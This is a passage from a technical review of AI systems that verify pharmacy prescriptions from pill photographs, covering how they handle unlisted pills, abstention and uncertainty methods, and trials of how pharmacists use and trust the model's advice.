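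A poor copy, by contrast, may have an imprint that is too shallow or in the wrong typeface, which makes it an unlisted pill that closely resembles a listed one. Lang and colleagues mention counterfeit screening as a possible use of methods that detect small differences. Detecting a poor copy this way would require images that show the flaw and a network that responds to it.

Different pills can also look identical to the camera. If glare covers the imprint or the picture has too few pixels, two strengths of a drug may produce the same image. Better lighting or a sharper camera can solve that problem, but neither can reveal a counterfeit that looks exactly like the real pill.

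### When a wrong name becomes a false accept

A classifier that can only choose from a fixed list of pills will always misidentify an unlisted one, but in verification this often does no harm. For example, a model might identify an unlisted white tablet as allopurinol with 99% confidence. If the tablet is in a vial labeled amiodarone, the identification doesn't match the label, so the system correctly rejects the misfill. The system would wrongly approve the vial only if it were labeled allopurinol.

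The risk therefore depends both on what the model calls the pill and on which vials the pill ends up in. For a given unlisted pill:

false accept rate = Σ q(k) × p(k)

Here q(k) is the share of misfills with this pill that are in vials labeled k, and p(k) is the share of photographs in which the model identifies the pill as k. The sum covers all listed products.

If the pill were equally likely to end up in a vial with any of 345 labels, the false accept rate would be 1 in 345, or about 0.3%. The rate is the same whether the model always gives the pill one name or spreads its answers across the list, because the p(k) values add up to 1. This rate is still more than 100 times the one in 40,000 estimated earlier for a random mix-up between listed pills, which the model nearly always names correctly.

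Real mix-ups are less random. Suppose the model identifies the unlisted tablet as allopurinol in 95% of photographs, and 30% of misfills with that tablet are in vials labeled allopurinol. The system would then approve at least 28.5% of the misfills. A new strength from a familiar manufacturer could be especially risky. Staff may confuse it with the older strength because the drug name and the tablets are so similar, and the model may confuse the two because the tablets look alike.

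A matcher has similar protection. An unlisted pill can closely resemble many other products without being falsely accepted, as long as it is far enough from the reference image for the labeled product.

The label also limits the harm from empty bottles. If the model gives every empty bottle the same name, the system will approve an empty vial only when its label has that name. The protection is weaker if the training photographs included empty bottles tagged with drug codes, as the mail-order collection probably did.

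In identification, there is no label to check the model's answer against. If a nurse photographs a loose tablet that a patient has brought to the hospital, and the tablet isn't one the model can name, every name it can return is wrong. Showing its five most likely answers doesn't help, because the right one can't be among them. The nurse could catch some of these errors by comparing the name with the patient's medication list, but a tablet that looks like one the patient takes would still pass.

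## Rules for measuring uncertainty and declining to answer

Under an abstention rule, the system gives an answer only when a score reaches a cutoff. Ge and Wang define a similar rule for medical images, in which the model returns "unknown" if the image meets some condition and its most probable answer otherwise. The simplest score is confidence. Other scores measure how far the photograph is from the training photographs, or how much the outputs of several versions of the network differ.

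Coverage shows how often the system gives a verdict. A second figure shows how reliable those verdicts are:

error rate among answered cases = wrong verdicts / cases with a verdict

If a system gives a verdict on 9,500 of 10,000 vials and gets 19 wrong, its error rate on answered vials is 0.2%. Raising the minimum score for giving a verdict lowers this rate only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. If scores were random, raising the minimum would refer more vials to the pharmacist, and the remaining verdicts would be wrong just as often.

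Like overall accuracy, this rate doesn't separate false alarms from false accepts, so a pharmacy also needs to know what share of misfills the system approves.

### A 0.9 cutoff on the 2021 model

Lester and colleagues didn't apply a cutoff to their mail-order model, but they published the number of test photographs in each range of confidence. The model's confidence was at least 0.9 for 62,802 of the 65,274 photographs. With a cutoff of 0.9, it would have referred the other 2,472 (3.8%), for a coverage of 96.2%.

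Most of those referrals would have been unnecessary, because the model would have been right on more than three-quarters of them even if they included all 571 of its errors. The model was underconfident between 0.7 and 0.8, where it correctly identified 89.0% of 471 photographs. It was also underconfident between 0.2 and 0.3, where it correctly identified 36.1% of 36. Its average confidence over the whole test was 98.39%, slightly below its accuracy of 99.13%.

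Those two ranges contain 75 errors, so at most 496 errors had a confidence above 0.9. The error rate among answered photographs would be at most 0.79%, compared with 0.87% without a cutoff. It could be much lower if many errors fell in the other low ranges.

An average US community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, according to the 2025 trial by Lester and colleagues. If 3.8% of them fell below the cutoff, the pharmacist would get about 46 referrals a week.

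### Why calibration doesn't cover unlisted pills

A calibration test groups photographs by the model's confidence and measures how often the model is right in each group. Every pill in the 2021 test had a code on the model's list, so the model could be right about any of them. When a pill is not on the list, every name the model can return is wrong, whatever its confidence. A test of listed pills, however large, cannot show how often the model will give unlisted pills a high confidence such as 0.99.

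Suppose a model correctly identifies 99.5% of the listed pills to which it gives a confidence above 0.9. If unlisted pills make up 2% of all the photographs with confidence above 0.9, the model's accuracy on those photographs is 0.98 × 99.5%, or about 97.5%. The pharmacy can't work out the share of unlisted pills from the original test.

Correcting the calibration doesn't help much with detecting unfamiliar images either. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by one number before softmax turns them into probabilities. Developers choose the number that makes confidence match accuracy on familiar images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 ways of detecting unfamiliar medical images in trained networks. It measured each method's AUROC, the chance that the method rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar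 one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. On unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, confidence averaged 53.2% without temperature scaling and 52.8% with it.

### Top probability and energy

Top probability, also called confidence, is a useful warning of confusion between listed products because it falls when two or more of them fit the photograph about equally well. For example, if glare hides the digit on a paroxetine tablet, the network may give N3 and N4 about 50% each, and the rule will refer the vial.

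A confidence cutoff fails when an unlisted pill looks much more like one listed product than any other. In an example from surgery, Gutbrod and colleagues' network had an average confidence of 79% when it identified a familiar instrument as a grasper, but 94% when it gave the same answer for instruments from a different kind of operation. A cutoff between those averages would have referred many of the familiar images and accepted the network's answer for many of the unfamiliar ones.

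Energy uses the raw scores before softmax removes their overall level:

energy = −ln[exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

Here z(k) is the score for product k, and lower energy means a more familiar photograph. In the earlier made-up example with three listed pills, confidence was almost the same for the listed pill (99.7%) and the unlisted one (99.1%). Their energies are −8.0 and −6.0, so a cutoff at −7 would separate them.

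The energy method relies on unlisted pills producing weaker scores than listed ones, but an unlisted pill with the same color and shape as a listed one may not. Listed products can also differ in their usual energy, so one cutoff may not suit them all. In Gutbrod and colleagues' tests on similar-looking images, energy averaged 48.8%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. On surgical instruments it scored 40.2%, so when an unfamiliar image was paired with a familiar one, it usually rated the unfamiliar image as more familiar.

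### Distance from the known pills

A system can instead measure how far a photograph's embedding lies from those of the training photographs. The nearest-neighbor method uses the distance to the closest stored embedding, or to one of the closest few. The Mahalanobis method compares the photograph with the average for each product:

distance to product k = √[(e − m(k))ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − m(k))]

Here e is the new embedding, m(k) is the average embedding for product k, and S describes how much photographs of the same product usually vary in each direction. A difference counts for less in a direction where those photographs vary a lot. For example, if brightness changes from one vial to the next, a photograph's being darker adds little to its distance. The system uses the smallest distance to any product or, in verification, the distance to the labeled product.

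This should catch a gloved hand or a tablet unlike any on the list if the network gives it an unusual embedding. An unlisted pill can pass if the network never learned to recognize the imprint that distinguishes it. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' experiment, the embeddings of dogs fell among those of cats. A new camera can move the embeddings of listed pills away from their averages, causing the system to refer vials that contain the right medicine.

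The ePillID results suggested that a single distance cutoff for all products works badly. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) proposes a separate cutoff for each class, which requires only images of known classes. A pharmacy would score correct photographs of each product and set that product's cutoff so that, say, 1% of them fall beyond it. About 1% of correct vials of each product would then go to the pharmacist, but the method does not limit how many unlisted pills pass. A product whose photographs vary widely would get a loose cutoff.

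### Dropout and the Michigan model

Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen units in a network, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same photograph through the network many times. Each run switches off a different random set of units, so the probabilities vary slightly between runs.

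The later Michigan model applies this to a ResNet-34 with 352 drug codes, as Kim and colleagues describe. For each photograph, it produces 50 probability vectors, each a list of 352 probabilities that add up to 1. It then averages the 50 values for each code:

average p(k) = [p₁(k) + p₂(k) + … + p₅₀(k)] / 50

The model returns the code with the highest average. A pharmacy could set a cutoff on that average, but the average doesn't show how much the 50 runs disagree. Suppose two photographs both have an average of 0.6 for the N3 tablet. For the first, every run gives N3 a probability of 0.6 and N4 a probability of 0.4, perhaps because the digit is blurred. For the second, 30 runs give N3 a probability close to 1, and the other 20 give N4 a probability close to 1. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is zero for the first photograph and 0.49 for the second. Disagreement like that in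 the second photograph could be a sign of an unfamiliar pill.

Some medical systems measure uncertainty by how much repeated predictions for the same input vary. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, a network that looks for diabetic eye disease uses the average of these predictions as its answer and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning* describes a system that grades a protein in tissue samples. It analyzes each sample 256 times, combines confidence and consistency into one score, and accepts a grade only if the score passes a cutoff for that grade.

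The Michigan group used the 50 runs to inform pharmacists. In the 2025 trial by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists saw the model's recommendation to accept or reject each vial, and half of them also saw a chart of its probabilities. The trial didn't test abstention, because the model made a recommendation for every vial.

Dropout can't detect an unlisted pill when all 50 runs give the same wrong name. In Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, confidence with dropout averaged 53.0%, nearly identical to the confidence from a single run.

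### Ensembles and training on outsiders

An ensemble combines networks that developers have trained separately. Its members can differ more than dropout runs do, since each starts from different random numbers and may learn different features. An ensemble also takes more work and computing resources than dropout, because developers have to train, store and update every network. As with dropout runs, the members can all give the same wrong name.

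An ensemble may detect unfamiliar inputs better if its members are less alike. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) describes a Google system for photographs of skin conditions. It combined networks with different earlier training and different training objectives. This ensemble detected unfamiliar conditions better than one whose members shared a design.

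The researchers also trained the system on examples of conditions it was not supposed to diagnose. It was meant to name 26 common conditions and refer 199 rare ones. They used 68 of the rare conditions for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for the final test, with no overlap. Each rare training condition had its own output, and the total probability across those outputs was the warning score. The AUROC was 79.4%, compared with 75.6% when all the rare training conditions shared one output.

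A pharmacy software maker could do the same with tablets that its customers don't stock. Softmax could then assign probability to something other than the listed products. This would work best for a new tablet that looked more like one of the unstocked tablets than like any listed product.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a chosen error rate into a cutoff, and returns a set of possible products instead of one name. Suppose a pharmacy wants the set to include the right product for at least 99% of vials. It would take these steps:

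1. Set aside 999 labeled photographs that the network has not trained on.
2. For each one, calculate 1 − p(true product), which is high when the network gives the right product a low probability.
3. Sort the 999 values from lowest to highest and use the 990th as the cutoff q.
4. For a new photograph, include every product k for which 1 − p(k) is no greater than q.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 999, its value for the true product is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 99% chance of being among the first 990. This holds even if the network is badly calibrated, though the sets may be large. The system could abstain whenever the set is empty or contains more than one product.

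The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that any order of the old and new photographs is equally likely. A new manufacturer's tablet violates this condition because photographs of it can appear only after the pharmacy has chosen the cutoff. The correct NDC also isn't on the model's list, so no set can include it. If 5% of vials hold such tablets, the share of sets with the right product could fall to about 94%. Those vials won't necessarily produce empty sets. If the network assigns a high probability to allopurinol, the set may contain only allopurinol.

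Even with exchangeable data, the 99% guarantee is an average over all vials, so it can hold even if the sets for a rare product such as amiodarone always leave out the right name. A useful 99% guarantee for one product requires at least 99 set-aside photographs of that product. Half of the products in the 2021 test set had 81 or fewer.

The guarantee also covers only part of verification. If the system approves a vial whenever the labeled product is in the set, false alarms will affect at most about 1% of correctly filled vials. But a vial labeled N3 and filled with N4 may produce a set containing both, and the system would approve it. Requiring the labeled product to be the only one in the set would catch that misfill. A false accept would then occur only when the set left out the true product. However, the 1% limit on such omissions applies to ordinary vials and may not hold for misfills,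 which may involve look-alikes far more often.

### How many alerts would be real

Even a system that catches nearly every misfill will produce mostly false alarms, because misfills are so rare. Here is an illustration with 10,000 prescriptions, which rests on three assumptions:

- There are 25 misfills. This matches the 0.25% error rate that Lester and colleagues cite, although their figure also includes wrong labels.
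- The system catches 24 of them. This number is invented, as the 2021 study didn't test misfilled vials.
- The system raises a false alarm on 0.9% of correctly filled vials, which is roughly how often the 2021 model gave the wrong name.

The 9,975 correctly filled vials produce about 90 false alarms. Together with the 24 real alerts, that makes 114:

share of alerts that are real = 24 / (24 + 90) = 21%

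About one alert in five is real. If there were 14 misfills, which is closer to the rate in the North Dakota records, and the system caught 13 of them, about one alert in eight would be real.

Abstention adds to the pharmacist's work. If the system also referred vials with a confidence below 0.9, and these made up 3.8% of correct fills as in 2021, it would refer about 380 correctly filled vials. Some of these would have caused false alarms anyway, and judging by the 2021 counts, at most about 76 false alarms would remain above the cutoff. The pharmacist would check roughly 400 to 480 vials instead of 114. At a minute each, the extra checks would take about five to six hours and could catch at most one more misfill.

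If the remaining misfill is certain to have low confidence, the cutoff is worthwhile when avoiding a false accept is worth more than about 290 to 360 extra checks. If that misfill is an unlisted look-alike with 99% confidence, the extra checks do not catch it.

Guha Roy and Ren judged their skin diagnosis system with a similar set of penalties. The penalty was 1 point for a wrong diagnosis and 0.5 for abstaining on a condition that the system was supposed to diagnose. For those conditions, the penalties favor answering whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. A pharmacy would need to set a much smaller penalty for referring a vial to the pharmacist than for a false accept. If the penalty for a false accept is 300 times the penalty for a referral, the pharmacist should check any vial with more than a 1 in 300 chance of being a false accept.

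All of this assumes that nobody checks the vials the system approves. If a pharmacist still checks all 10,000, alerts and referrals may show which vials to examine more closely, but they don't reduce the number of checks.

### Tests on other unfamiliar images

A limited search of preprints, medical papers and the web found no study that tests whether a pill-identification model rejects products that are not on its list. Software makers may have run such tests without publishing them. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from other kinds of images.

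Gutbrod and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained one network to recognize dividing cells in tumor samples, one to name surgical instruments and one to tell healthy brain scans from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The table gives AUROC for unfamiliar images that were fairly similar to the training images.

| Method | Tumor cells | Surgical instruments | Brain scans | Average |
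|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, final embedding | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| Top probability | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 55.8% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 53.0% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

The top row may overstate how well that method would work on pills. It combines distances from many layers of one network, including early layers that respond to simple features such as edges and colors. Those features change with the scanner, and most of the unfamiliar images came from different equipment. The method did much worse on tumor images from the same scanner and institution as the training images, where only the type of cell was new. A pharmacy would face the same problem whenever it photographed an unlisted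 tablet with its usual camera. The method also needed examples of unfamiliar images to set the weight of each layer.

The best method can change with the network. *Open Horizons* (2025) compares four methods on three ready-made networks, using images from outside medicine. With a ResNet-50, energy was best at 64.6%, while the two distance methods scored 48.1% and 52.6%. With CLIP, a network that learned from pictures and their captions, all four methods scored between 84% and 88%, with nearest-neighbor distance slightly ahead. A pharmacy that replaced its network would have to compare the methods again.

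Training a network to reject unfamiliar images can make it less accurate on familiar ones. In *UCDSC*, Aditya, Kumar and Shigwan (2026) trained networks to keep each familiar class close to a fixed point and push unrelated pictures away from it. Across five medical collections, AUROC ranged from 74% for kidney cells to 90% for blood cells. On the kidney cells, AUROC rose from 70.5% to 74.3% compared with an earlier version of the method, but accuracy on the familiar cells fell from 77.4% to 67.3%. Four of the five collections had pictures only 28 pixels across, which is too small to show most pill imprints.

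*Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), the closest parallel to identifying look-alike tablets, tests systems that match photographs of nearly identical dwarf statues to a reference collection. To make a statue unknown, the researchers removed every photograph of it from the collection. They then set a cutoff that accepted 90% of photographs of known statues. At that cutoff, the best of three networks also accepted 21.6% of photographs of unknown statues, and the worst accepted 67.4%.

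Using the gap between the best match and the second-best statue, instead of the best match alone, roughly halved these false acceptances. For pills, this would help when an unlisted tablet resembled two listed ones about equally. It wouldn't help with a new green triangular tablet if the list had only one green triangle, because the second-best match would score much lower. The rule might also refer many correct vials of N3 and N4 paroxetine, whose scores are naturally close.

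### A fair test for pills

A fair test would extend the one suggested earlier for ePillID, which removes whole products from the training set and the reference library. Researchers would also keep those products out of the photographs they use to choose cutoffs, and would hold out some manufacturers completely. Results could be quite different for a new strength from a familiar company, which may share its typeface and tablet design with listed products, than for a new company's tablets, which may have an unfamiliar logo.

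If the method needs unlisted pills for training or tuning, those products should not appear in the final test. Guha Roy and Ren kept their rare conditions separate this way. The same camera should photograph the listed and held-out pills, in the same kind of vial, because a method could otherwise score well by detecting the change of camera. A separate part of the test could use a new camera with listed pills to measure how many correct vials the system refers.

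The misfills should include look-alikes. For each held-out product, a pharmacist could choose the listed products most similar in color, shape, size and imprint, without seeing the model's answers. Researchers would then put the held-out tablets into vials labeled for those products. They would also test mix-ups between two listed products, including different strengths from one company, and some random mix-ups for comparison. The test should also include correctly filled vials of the held-out product, to see whether the system passes them to a person or wrongly reports a misfill.

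Researchers should choose the cutoff before the final test, using correctly filled vials of listed products. For example, they could set it for 96% coverage on those vials and then report the share of misfills the system approves. Using the same coverage for every method makes the results comparable. Reporting results at 90% and 99% would also help, because the best method may depend on how many referrals the pharmacy can handle.

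*SmoothOperator* (2026) reverses the comparison by setting the cutoff so that the model accepts 5% of unknown images, then reporting the share of known images that it both accepts and names correctly. A pharmacy would probably want a limit well below 5%. Unlike AUROC, both designs measure how the model performs at a particular cutoff.

Studies should report results separately for each held-out product and manufacturer. *PHOEBI* (2026), a test on microscope images of bacteria, holds out each of six species in turn. Some rejection scores varied much more than nearest-neighbor distance did, depending on which species was held out. A single choice of held-out pills could similarly make a method look better or worse than it is.

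The test also needs enough misfills. If the system approves none of 300 independent misfills, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of false accepts is below 1%. Three hundred photographs of the same three tablets would not count as 300 independent cases, because the system might handle those three well and fail on other tablets.

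## Experiments with pharmacists who receive the model's advice

A pharmacist who sees the model's advice can overrule it, so wrong advice leads to a dispensing error only if the pharmacist follows it. The Michigan group that developed the mail-order models has studied how pharmacists use such advice, first in focus groups and then in two online experiments.

### What pharmacists asked for

For *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (2023), Zheng, Rowell and colleagues held three rounds of online discussions with eight pharmacists between September 2021 and July 2022. The pharmacists sketched the screens they wanted and commented on prototypes. The pharmacists check a vial against a mental list that includes imprint, color, shape, size and quantity, and they wanted to see that the software had checked the same things. They also liked having accept, reject and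 unsure as options.

The final prototype had four parts:

- Ticks and crosses showed whether the pill's characteristics matched those of the labeled product.
- A histogram showed the 50 probabilities that the model's dropout runs gave to the product it had named. A single peak meant the model was certain, and a flat spread meant it was not.
- A picture showed the product that the model considered second most likely.
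- A status light was green for a match, red for a mismatch and yellow for unsure, which appeared when the model's probabilities fell below a threshold.

The ticks are easy to misread. The software looks up the description of whichever product the model has named and compares it with the description of the labeled product, without measuring the color or reading the imprint in the photograph. If the model mistakes N4 paroxetine for N3 in a vial labeled N3, the screen shows a tick for the imprint, even though the tablets are marked N4.

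The pharmacists also discussed how to divide the work with the model. The model could check each vial after the pharmacist and raise an alert if its identification differed. It could check first and leave the final decision to the pharmacist. Or it could approve vials by itself and refer only those it identified with low confidence, which is a form of abstention. The pharmacists generally favored a mixture, in which the model would handle low-risk medicines and a person would check high-risk medicines and doubtful vials. They worried that people would check less carefully once the model had approved a vial, and they couldn't agree on where to set the threshold for referral.

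One pharmacist pointed out that during a shortage, a pharmacy may have to buy from an unfamiliar manufacturer or from abroad, and the product's code may not be in the system's database. The later experiments didn't test this situation, and they gave pharmacists only two options, accept or reject.

### A trial with 30 pharmacists

Lester and colleagues ran their randomized trial online from January to May 2023. Each of 30 licensed US pharmacists checked a block of 100 vials with the model's advice and a block of 100 without it, and the order of the two blocks was randomized. The screen showed a reference image of the correct product next to a photograph of the filled vial, and the pharmacist clicked to accept or reject it.

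Fifteen pharmacists saw a plain verdict of four boxes, for imprint, color, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet). Four green ticks meant accept, and anything else meant reject. The other 15 saw the same boxes and the histogram.

Of the 100 vials with advice, 24 were misfills. The model rejected 22 of them and approved two. It also approved 60 of the 76 correctly filled vials and wrongly rejected 16. Its advice was right for 82 vials, but it identified the pills correctly in only 79. In the other three, all misfills, it named the wrong product, but that product didn't match the label either, so it still correctly rejected the vial.

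Besides the trial report, the group has published two papers on this experiment. Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed the pharmacists' trust in the model, and Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, analyzed where they looked. The trust paper has the trial's ethics review number, and the eye-tracking paper has the trial's registration number, so all three papers describe the same 30 people and can't count as independent confirmation of one another.

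### Right and wrong decisions

Pharmacists made the right decision for 91.3% of vials without advice, 93.1% with the histogram and 94.2% with the plain verdict. The table breaks this down by kind of advice. Its figures without advice cover all the misfills, or all the correctly filled vials, in the block without AI.

| The model's advice | Vials per pharmacist | Right without advice | Right with plain verdict | Right with histogram |
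|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a misfill | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Approves a correct fill | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Approves a misfill | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Rejects a correct fill | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The plain verdict has the highest overall accuracy mainly because 60 of the 100 vials were correct fills that the model approved, and pharmacists with the plain verdict accepted nearly all of them. Multiplying the published percentages by the number of decisions gives separate rates for false accepts and false alarms:

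| Who decided | False accepts, as a share of misfills | False alarms, as a share of correct fills |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists without advice | 18.8% | 5.4% |
| Pharmacists with the plain verdict | 9.4% (34 of 360) | 4.6% (52 of 1,140) |
| Pharmacists with the histogram | 5.0% (18 of 360) | 7.5% (86 of 1,140) |
| The model alone | 8.3% (2 of 24) | 21.1% (16 of 76) |

Pharmacists approved far fewer misfills with either kind of advice than without it, and they overruled most of the model's false alarms. However, the vials with advice were different from those without it, so some of the drop in approved misfills could have come from easier pictures.

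### Whether the histogram prevents false accepts

When the model approved a misfill, pharmacists who saw the histogram made the right decision 25 times out of 30 (83.3%), and those who saw the plain verdict did so 23 times out of 30 (76.7%). Each group had 15 pharmacists, who each saw two such vials. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protects pharmacists in this situation, but the groups differed by only two decisions.

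A difference of two wrong decisions could easily be due to chance. The two groups made 12 wrong decisions between them. If those had been divided at random, the groups would have differed by at least two about 75% of the time. The trial would have needed about 560 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. It would have needed even more because decisions by the same person or about the same vial tend to be alike.

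Kim and colleagues' trust paper gives another reason for doubt. When the model approved a misfilled vial, the histogram showed high certainty, so pharmacists got no warning about that vial. The histogram could have helped only by making them more careful in general.

The 22 misfills that the model correctly rejected provide better evidence for the histogram. Pharmacists who saw the plain verdict overruled the model and approved the misfill in 27 of 330 decisions, compared with 13 of 330 for those who saw the histogram. For 16 of these 22 vials, the histogram was spread out and had bars of several colors. One pharmacist told the researchers that red and yellow bars were a reason to slow down. The histogram may have prompted pharmacists to check the vial again, which can reveal the mismatch. If so, the histogram helps only with mix-ups that leave the model unsure.

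The trial also gives little evidence that the plain verdict leads pharmacists to approve misfills they would otherwise have caught. Without advice, pharmacists rejected 81.2% of misfills, or about 24 out of 30. When the plain verdict was wrong, they rejected 23 out of 30.

### False alarms and over-reliance

Over-reliance is clearer when the model wrongly rejects a correct fill. Pharmacists followed that advice in 45 of 240 decisions (18.8%) when shown the plain verdict and 33 of 240 (13.8%) when shown the histogram. Without advice, they rejected 5.4% of correct fills.

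Part of that gap may be due to the photographs. The researchers took these 16 vials from the model's real mistakes, and a photograph that misleads a model may also be harder for a person. Showing the same photographs to other pharmacists without advice would separate the effect of the photographs from the effect of the advice.

The groups also differed when the model correctly approved a vial. Pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected 53 of 900 such vials, while those who saw the plain verdict rejected 7 of 900. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists more cautious. However, Kim and colleagues report that the histogram showed a solid green bar for all of these vials. The histogram group's rejection rate (5.9%) was also about the same as that of pharmacists who checked correct fills without advice (5.4%).

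The plain-verdict group's 0.8% is the more unusual figure. People who saw only four green ticks may have tended to accept them without much further checking. That saves work when the vial is correct but would be dangerous if the model had approved a misfill. The trial had too few such misfills to show whether this happened.

The choice of display also affects the pharmacy's workload. If the trial's rates applied to the earlier illustration of 10,000 prescriptions with 25 misfills, then compared with the plain verdict, the histogram would prevent about one false accept and add about 300 false alarms. These false alarms would be correctly filled prescriptions that a pharmacist had rejected, so staff would have to recheck or refill them.

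### Speed and attention

Pharmacists who saw the histogram were faster than those who saw the plain verdict in all four situations. When the model correctly rejected a misfill, they took 5.41 seconds, compared with 6.33 for the plain verdict. When it wrongly rejected a correct fill, they took 7.61 seconds, compared with 9.28. The histogram group was also faster than pharmacists without advice, except when the model wrongly rejected a correct fill. The plain verdict didn't save time over no advice in any situation.

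The histogram may not be the only reason. That group also happened to be younger, with an average age of 36 compared with 43. Only one of its 15 members had worked for 21 years or more, compared with five in the other group. The statistical analysis accounts for some people being quicker than others, but the paper doesn't report how fast each group was without advice.

Tsai and colleagues tracked the pharmacists' eyes through their webcams. In about 42% of checks with advice, the pharmacist looked at the four boxes before looking at either picture. The model's advice could therefore have influenced how they saw the pills.

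Where pharmacists looked last before deciding also varied with the advice they received. They looked last at the filled vial in 66% of checks without advice, 48% with the plain verdict and 24% with the histogram. In the histogram group, they looked last at the histogram in 51% of checks. They may have relied on it for the final decision, or they may have looked at it last just because of where it was on the screen.

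The histogram didn't reduce the time pharmacists spent looking at the vial. Their median was 0.92 seconds with the histogram and 0.80 seconds with the plain verdict or no advice. They looked longer when the advice was wrong (a median of 1.30 seconds) than when it was right (0.81 seconds).

Longer looks at the vial are hard to reconcile with faster decisions, but reaction time covers the whole check, while the eye-tracking figure covers only time spent looking at one picture. Tsai and colleagues also removed checks with extreme values.

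Tsai and colleagues recommend the simpler display because they think the histogram may overload pharmacists, while Lester and colleagues recommend the histogram because they believe it is safer. The data don't show which display is better, since the groups were small and the trial included only two misfills that the model approved.

### What happened to trust

After each check with advice, the software showed pharmacists whether their decision was right, and they rated their trust in the model from 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues found that trust at the end of the experiment was higher with the histogram (P = .04). They used a one-sided test, which tests for a difference in only one direction, and a two-sided test would have given a P value of about .07. Average trust over the whole block was 76.9 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

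Higher trust is useful only if the model is accurate, so changes in trust from one vial to the next are more informative. The histogram made pharmacists' trust rise more when the model approved a correct fill and fall more when it approved a misfill. Kim and colleagues suggest that trust fell more because the model had made the error with high confidence.

In a pharmacy, nobody would tell the pharmacist about such an error straight away. The pharmacist might learn of it only if a patient noticed the wrong tablets, or not at all. Trust in the model could then stay high after the kinds of mistakes that lowered it in the experiment.

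Trust also fell in the histogram group when the model correctly rejected a misfill, but rose in the plain-verdict group. This is probably because the histogram was spread out for most of these vials, which made the model look unsure when its advice was most useful. Over months of work, this could lead pharmacists to dismiss correct alerts, but during the trial the histogram group still followed 96.1% of these rejections.

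Some pharmacists found the histogram hard to interpret. One thought it would be too much for people uncomfortable with statistics. Another was skeptical at first but came to trust it after seeing more examples.

### Advice before or after the first decision

Showing the model's advice before the pharmacist decides can influence what the pharmacist sees. If the pharmacist decides first, the model's mistaken approval of a vial can't affect that decision, but the pharmacist has to reconsider whenever the model's advice differs, even if the advice is wrong.

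Research in other fields is divided on whether advice works better before or after people make their own judgment. Kim and colleagues, in their September 2026 study of timing, cite one experiment in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses when the advice came afterwards, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it first. The radiologists who received it afterwards rarely changed their minds.

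Fifty pharmacists took part in the study between April and December 2024. Each completed three blocks of 100 checks. In one block, the model's four boxes were on the screen from the start. In another, the model's advice appeared only if it differed from the pharmacist's first decision, and the pharmacist was then asked to confirm or change that decision. The third block had no advice.

The study measured changes in trust from one check to the next, so it can't show which timing prevents more false accepts. On average, trust changed by 6.1 points when the advice came first and 5.6 when it came afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's mistakes lowered trust by an average of 15.8 points, while its correct answers raised it by 3.0.

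When advice came after the pharmacists' first decisions, trust changed by an average of 15.8 points if the model interrupted and 2.8 if it did not. The first decisions were usually right, so about four out of five interruptions were mistakes. The larger change may therefore reflect the mistakes as much as the interruptions. Most interruptions might also be false alarms in a working pharmacy, where misfills are rare.

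The paper reports one clear difference between the two timings. When the model wrongly rejected a correct fill, trust fell by 17.8 points if the advice came afterwards and 16.0 if it came first. The gap is small on a 100-point scale, and it is open to question because the paper's rating counts seem inconsistent with the study design. For advice shown first, the paper lists 76 ratings after wrongly rejected correct fills, although 50 pharmacists with 16 such vials each should have produced about 800. It lists 800 ratings for misfills that the model misidentified, although there should have been no more than 250. The labels on these two rows may have been switched.

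This third wave of the group's research aimed to find out whether the timing of advice affects speed, accuracy and trust, according to *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice With Interpretable Machine Intelligence*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registration entry. The entry has the same ethics review number as the timing study. It lists the study as completed, with 68 people enrolled, and excludes anyone who took part in the earlier waves. Neither the entry nor the September 2026 paper reports accuracy results, which would show whether pharmacists who decide first catch more of the misfills that the model approves.

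### How the experiments differed from a pharmacy

The researchers included many errors so that each pharmacist would see enough of them in about an hour. About a quarter of the vials were misfills, roughly 100 times the 0.25% error rate cited earlier for real prescriptions, and the model was wrong far more often than in its ordinary test.

This probably made the pharmacists unusually suspicious. Even without advice, they rejected 5.4% of correct fills. At that rate, an average community pharmacy would send back about 65 good prescriptions a week. A pharmacist who goes weeks without seeing a misfill may look less carefully and rely more on a model that is nearly always right. But a rare error by the model might surprise the pharmacist more and damage their trust in it for longer. Neither experiment can show which effect would be stronger.

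The researchers also left out blurry photographs, which made the task fairer to the pharmacists but removed many of the cases in which a third option, "unsure", would have been most useful. The pharmacists worked from pictures on their own computers, so they couldn't tip the vial or pick up a tablet to find the imprint.

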